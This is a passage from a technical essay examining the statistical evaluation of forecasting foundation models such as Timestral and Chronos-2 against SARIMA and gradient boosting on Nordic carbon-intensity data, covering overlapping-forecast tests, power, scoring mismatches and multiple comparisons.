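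For the larger Timestral model against SARIMA in 2025, the mean difference was −1.347 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.104. Their ratio is −12.9, and multiplying it by the correction of 0.990 gives −12.8. With 14 origins, the correction is 0.749, which shrinks the statistic by a quarter.

### What overlap does to the sample size

Forecasts made one day apart share 72 of their 96 target hours, those made two days apart share 48, and those made three days apart share 24. If one model does unusually well on a single day, that day therefore improves its results at four origins.

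The cost of overlap is easy to calculate if the daily loss differences are independent and do not depend on when the forecast was made. The differences between four-day forecasts then have correlations of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 at gaps of one, two and three days. The long-run variance is

V = γ₀ × [1 + 2 × (0.75 + 0.5 + 0.25)] = 4 × γ₀

so the 361 origins provide about as much information as 90 independent forecasts, and the 14 origins about as much as four. An analyst who ignored the overlap would calculate a standard error half the correct size. In a long test, this would produce a significant difference between two equally good models about a third of the time instead of 5%.

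Stopping at three days also assumes that errors further apart are unrelated. Lerch and colleagues note that the errors of ideal forecasts k steps ahead are unrelated once they are k or more steps apart. But a real model can have the same weakness for weeks, so its errors can stay related for longer. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2024) explains that the test requires the correlation between loss differences to fade quickly enough, and that its normal approximation can be poor in small samples. In the 2025 test, though, even the weakest result would remain significant unless the true standard error were about four times the estimate.

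### The smallest detectable difference

Before running the foundation models, Nicolaysen calculated how large a true difference would have to be for the test to detect it 80% of the time:

smallest detectable difference = (t₀.₉₇₅ + t₀.₈₀) / c × √(V/n)

The two t values are quantiles of the t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. V was 7.65, calculated from the difference between SARIMA and gradient boosting in 2025. The same formula gives the figure for 50 origins.

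| Forecast origins | Correction c | Smallest detectable difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.749 | 2.989 |
| 50 | 0.930 | 1.20 |
| 361 | 0.990 | 0.413 |

About 50 daily forecasts would be enough to detect an advantage of 1.2 points, which is close to the foundation models' average advantage in 2025. Detecting an advantage half as large would take roughly four times as many.

Under the plan for the October test, any observed difference below 2.989 points counts as "not determined", whatever its p-value. If the true difference were 2.989 points, the observed difference would fall below that limit about half the time, so the rule has about 50% power at that size, not 80%.

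The plan also used the variance of the difference between the two baselines, which fluctuates more than the differences tested later. The reported 2025 statistics imply values of V between 3.0 and 5.3, which would lower the smallest detectable difference for 14 origins to between 1.9 and 2.5 points. All the differences observed in October were smaller than that too.

### Clear in 2025, undetermined in October

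The table shows average percentage errors, with the differences from SARIMA and gradient boosting in percentage points.

| Model | Error, 2025 | Against SARIMA | Against boosting | Error, October 2026 | Against SARIMA | Against boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timestral, 209 million parameters | 6.21% | −1.35 | −1.13 | 8.01% | −1.33 | −1.22 |
| Timestral, 5 million parameters | 6.25% | −1.31 | −1.09 | 8.42% | −0.92 | −0.81 |
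| Chronos-2 | 6.40% | −1.17 | −0.95 | 8.49% | −0.84 | −0.73 |
| Gradient boosting | 7.35% | – | – | 9.22% | – | – |
| SARIMA | 7.56% | – | – | 9.33% | – | – |

In 2025 all six differences were significant, with p below 0.0001. A seasonal naive forecast that repeated the previous week had an average error of 9.12%. Relative to that forecast, the larger Timestral model had a skill of 32% and SARIMA 17%. In October the differences all favoured the foundation models again, but each was classed as "not determined". Nicolaysen stresses that this does not mean the models are equally good.

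The baselines had a disadvantage in 2025 because their training data ended in December 2023, although they received recent values as inputs. Nicolaysen deliberately left the published baselines unchanged, which rules out tuning them to perform badly. But a power company would probably refit SARIMA more often, which could reduce the gap.

### Tiny p-values from 14 dates

Four of the six October comparisons had p-values below 0.05. The most extreme test statistic, −17.97, came from comparing the larger Timestral model with gradient boosting. In 2025 the same comparison had a similar average difference but a statistic of −9.97, even though it used 361 origins.

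The October statistic is so large because the estimated long-run variance was less than a hundredth of the 2025 estimate. With the 2025 variance, the statistic would have been about −1.6, which is not significant. October may have been an unusually steady month, but 14 overlapping forecasts are too few to tell.

Simulations show that the test is unreliable in such small samples. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, used nearly the same procedure as the Nordic study to compare equally accurate forecasts. With 16 forecasts made four steps ahead, a test that should reject equal accuracy 10% of the time did so 17% to 18% of the time. The estimated variance was negative in 5% to 12% of these samples, because negative covariances can outweigh γ₀. When the estimate is positive but close to zero, the test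 statistic can become very large.

For overlapping forecasts, Harvey and colleagues recommend a test by Coroneo and Iacone, which estimates the variance from the slowest fluctuations in the loss differences and uses stricter thresholds. With 14 origins, the threshold at the 5% level is 2.78 instead of 2.16. In the same simulations, the test rejected equal accuracy 9% to 10% of the time.

The "not determined" rule guards against an unusually small variance estimate, but it covers only percentage errors. In October all three foundation models had a lower CRPS than SARIMA, between 1.07 and 1.12 grams per kilowatt-hour against 1.42, and Nicolaysen reports p below 0.0001 for each. The plan specified this test in advance, but the p-values come from the same 14 overlapping origins as those for percentage errors and are no more trustworthy. Scoring the public 2025 quantile forecasts by CRPS would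 be a better test.

Small samples are even less suitable for testing a single extreme quantile. *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) proves that when outcomes are unlikely to exceed either forecast, the Diebold–Mariano test will nearly always show a significant difference in favor of one forecast, regardless of which, if either, is actually better. The lower forecast usually wins because no outcome exceeds it, as in M5's 28-day test.

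### Quantiles from a normal distribution

SARIMA's CRPS also depends on its quantiles, which Nicolaysen took from the fitted model's normal distribution because the published baseline has only point forecasts. Normal intervals are symmetrical, but carbon intensity in a zone with mostly hydropower can rise much further than it can fall. Nicolaysen acknowledges that SARIMA's intervals may explain part of the difference in CRPS.

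The results are consistent with this. The foundation models' CRPS was 21% to 24% lower than SARIMA's, while their percentage errors were only 9% to 14% lower. This comparison is rough because the two measures weight the zones differently. SARIMA's 80% intervals covered 83.5% of outcomes and those of both Timestral models covered 83.8%, so SARIMA's overall coverage was no worse. Building SARIMA's quantiles from its past errors instead, as historical simulation does, would show how much of the gap is due to the normal distribution.

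### The median is not the best forecast for percentage error

The foundation models' point forecasts are medians, which minimise the expected absolute error. The study scores them by percentage error, which has a different best forecast, and Nicolaysen does not discuss the mismatch. If f(y) is the probability density of the outcome, the expected percentage error of a forecast x is

∫ |y − x| × f(y)/y dy

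This is an absolute error weighted by 1/y, so the best forecast is the median of a distribution with density proportional to f(y)/y, which gives more weight to low outcomes than f does.

Suppose carbon intensity will be 20 grams with probability 0.4, 40 with probability 0.3 and 80 with probability 0.3. The median is 40, and forecasting it gives an expected percentage error of 0.4 × 100% + 0.3 × 50% = 55%. A forecast of 20 has an expected error of 0.3 × 50% + 0.3 × 75% = 37.5%. A model can therefore reduce its expected percentage error by forecasting below the median.

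The effect is much smaller when outcomes vary less. If carbon intensity is log-normal and its logarithm has standard deviation s, the forecast with the lowest expected percentage error is the median times e^(−s²). With s = 0.2, the median has an expected error of 16.2%, similar to the foundation models' errors in the southern Swedish zone SE4. The best forecast is 4% lower and has an expected error of 15.9%. In most of the other zones the errors were much smaller, so the mismatch probably raised the foundation models' errors only slightly.

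Scoring by percentage error may have penalized the baselines more than the foundation models. SARIMA forecasts a mean, and gradient boosting usually does too. When outcomes are skewed upwards, the mean is above the median and so further from the forecast that minimizes expected percentage error. Some of the foundation models' advantage could therefore come from forecasting the median instead of the mean.

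### Nine zones, one weather system

Each foundation model had a lower average error than SARIMA in all nine zones in 2025. If the zones were independent and the models equally good, the chance of a given foundation model doing this would be 1 in 512. But neighbouring zones have similar weather and trade electricity, so a model that does well in one will often do well in the next. The preregistered hypothesis required a win in at least five of the nine zones, which would happen half the time by chance even if the zones were independent.

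Nicolaysen treats the single-zone results as descriptive and runs the significance tests on the average over all nine zones. This is the right approach because each origin then contributes one number, however similar the zones are. But zones with large errors influence the average most, and SE4 alone accounts for 39% of the larger Timestral model's advantage over SARIMA.

The result for another hypothesis, that the advantage over SARIMA would be smallest in the Norwegian zone NO5, also depended on the scale of the errors. The advantage was smallest there in percentage points, but SARIMA's error in NO5 was only 0.72%, so no model could have gained much on that measure. Relative to SARIMA's error, the larger Timestral model's advantage was 17.9% in NO5 and smallest in SE1, at 13.8%. The plan included a warning that measuring in percentage points would favour the hypothesis.

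In October some zones contributed little information. Carbon intensity in NO5 stayed at exactly 24 grams throughout, and every model except gradient boosting forecast it perfectly. In NO2 and NO3, 54.5% and 41.6% of the hourly values were missing. The software filled up to the first six hours of each gap by linear interpolation towards the next known value, then repeated the last filled value for the rest of the gap. The study used this filled series both as model input and as the truth. If a gap spans a forecast origin, the interpolation can leak a later value into the input.

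Nicolaysen repeated the tests on the six zones without gaps. The foundation models' advantages were 1.17 to 1.67 points in 2025, when all were significant, and 0.98 to 1.66 points in October. The missing data therefore do not explain the main result.

### Sliding one step at a time or leaving no overlap

Other benchmarks place their forecast windows very differently. Xue, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *QUITOBENCH*, test point forecasts on 1,290 series of application traffic from the payment company Alipay and move the origin forward by one time step. A test period of T steps and a horizon of H steps give

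number of windows = T − H + 1

Starting a window every hour gives 1,489 windows per series, based on about 1,536 test hours and a 48-hour horizon. Elsewhere, the paper gives the hourly test period as 552 hours, which would allow only 505 windows. GIFT-Eval places its windows end to end and uses at most 20.

The 1,489 sliding windows cover the same 1,536 hours as 32 non-overlapping windows. At a horizon of 512 hours, there are 1,025 sliding windows but only three non-overlapping ones. If a model's error at a given hour didn't depend on when it made the forecast, sliding windows would add almost no information, because they would count the same hourly errors repeatedly.

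In practice the error does depend on the origin, so sliding windows help. Forty-eight-hour windows placed end to end always start at the same time of day, so a model that forecasts well at midnight and badly at noon could look better or worse depending on when the first window starts. Sliding windows average over all starting times. This makes the error estimate for each series more stable, as Xue and colleagues say, but it requires about 16 million predictions per model. Windows without overlap need far fewer predictions, and their errors are closer to independent, but neither method can make up for a test period that is too short.

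Large samples can also make small differences look important. Xue and colleagues found that CrossFormer, a neural network trained on the benchmark's data, beat Chronos-2 with a p-value of 2 × 10⁻⁶⁶. Their test treats results from one company over the same few weeks as independent. They call the two models practically equivalent because the average difference was only 0.067 standard deviations. This is debatable too, since CrossFormer's average error was 11% lower, which could matter to someone providing servers for the traffic.

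### Testing many models at once

The Nordic study ran six tests on each period. If all the models were equally good and the tests independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 26%. Nicolaysen therefore also reports p-values with Holm's adjustment, which multiplies the smallest of the six by six, the next by five and so on. The same four October results stayed below 0.05. But the adjustment corrects only for the number of tests, so it doesn't help if the variance estimates are too small.

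The six tests also don't compare the three foundation models with each other. *The Model Confidence Set* (Hansen, Lunde and Nason, 2011) presents a method for finding which of many models could be the best.

1. Start with all the models and test whether their expected losses are equal.
2. If the test rejects this, remove the model that performs worst.
3. Repeat until the test no longer rejects. The remaining models form the confidence set.

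With enough data, a 95% set includes the best model at least 95% of the time. Errors don't accumulate over repeated tests, because the procedure stops at the first test that doesn't reject. When the data contain little information, many models remain in the set, including some poor ones. In Hansen and colleagues' study of American inflation forecasts, few models remained for a period of volatile inflation, but a later, calmer period was much less informative.

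Chronos-2's error on the 2025 Nordic data is 0.18 points higher than that of the larger Timestral model, and this method could test whether that difference is enough to exclude Chronos-2. The test would have to allow for overlap, for example by resampling blocks of consecutive dates. The fev-bench bootstrap instead resamples tasks and keeps the dates fixed.

### Diebold's objection

Diebold (2015), one of the test's inventors, writes in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* that the test was meant for comparing forecasts, not models. He thinks researchers often misuse it to compare models in backtests, when simpler and more compelling methods can use the full sample. For instance, an analyst could fit both models to all the data and compare how well they fit, with a penalty for extra parameters.

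Hansen and Timmermann (2015) reply that the test would have had limited success if it had applied only to judgmental forecasts, such as those from surveys, because so few exist. Diebold's alternative also doesn't suit a zero-shot foundation model, because nobody fits the model to the Nordic data and its developer may not disclose what data it was trained on. A backtest on later dates is more practical for such models.

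The objection does limit the Nordic results. They show only that three pretrained models beat two particular baselines trained on old data, not that foundation models are better than SARIMA in general.

Nicolaysen is also collecting forecasts of the kind the test was designed for. Since registration, a daily job has issued forecasts from all the models a few hours after midnight, when most of the 96 target hours are still in the future. It timestamps each set and never backfills missed days. If few days are lost, the log should reach 50 origins around the end of December 2026, though all from one autumn and early winter.
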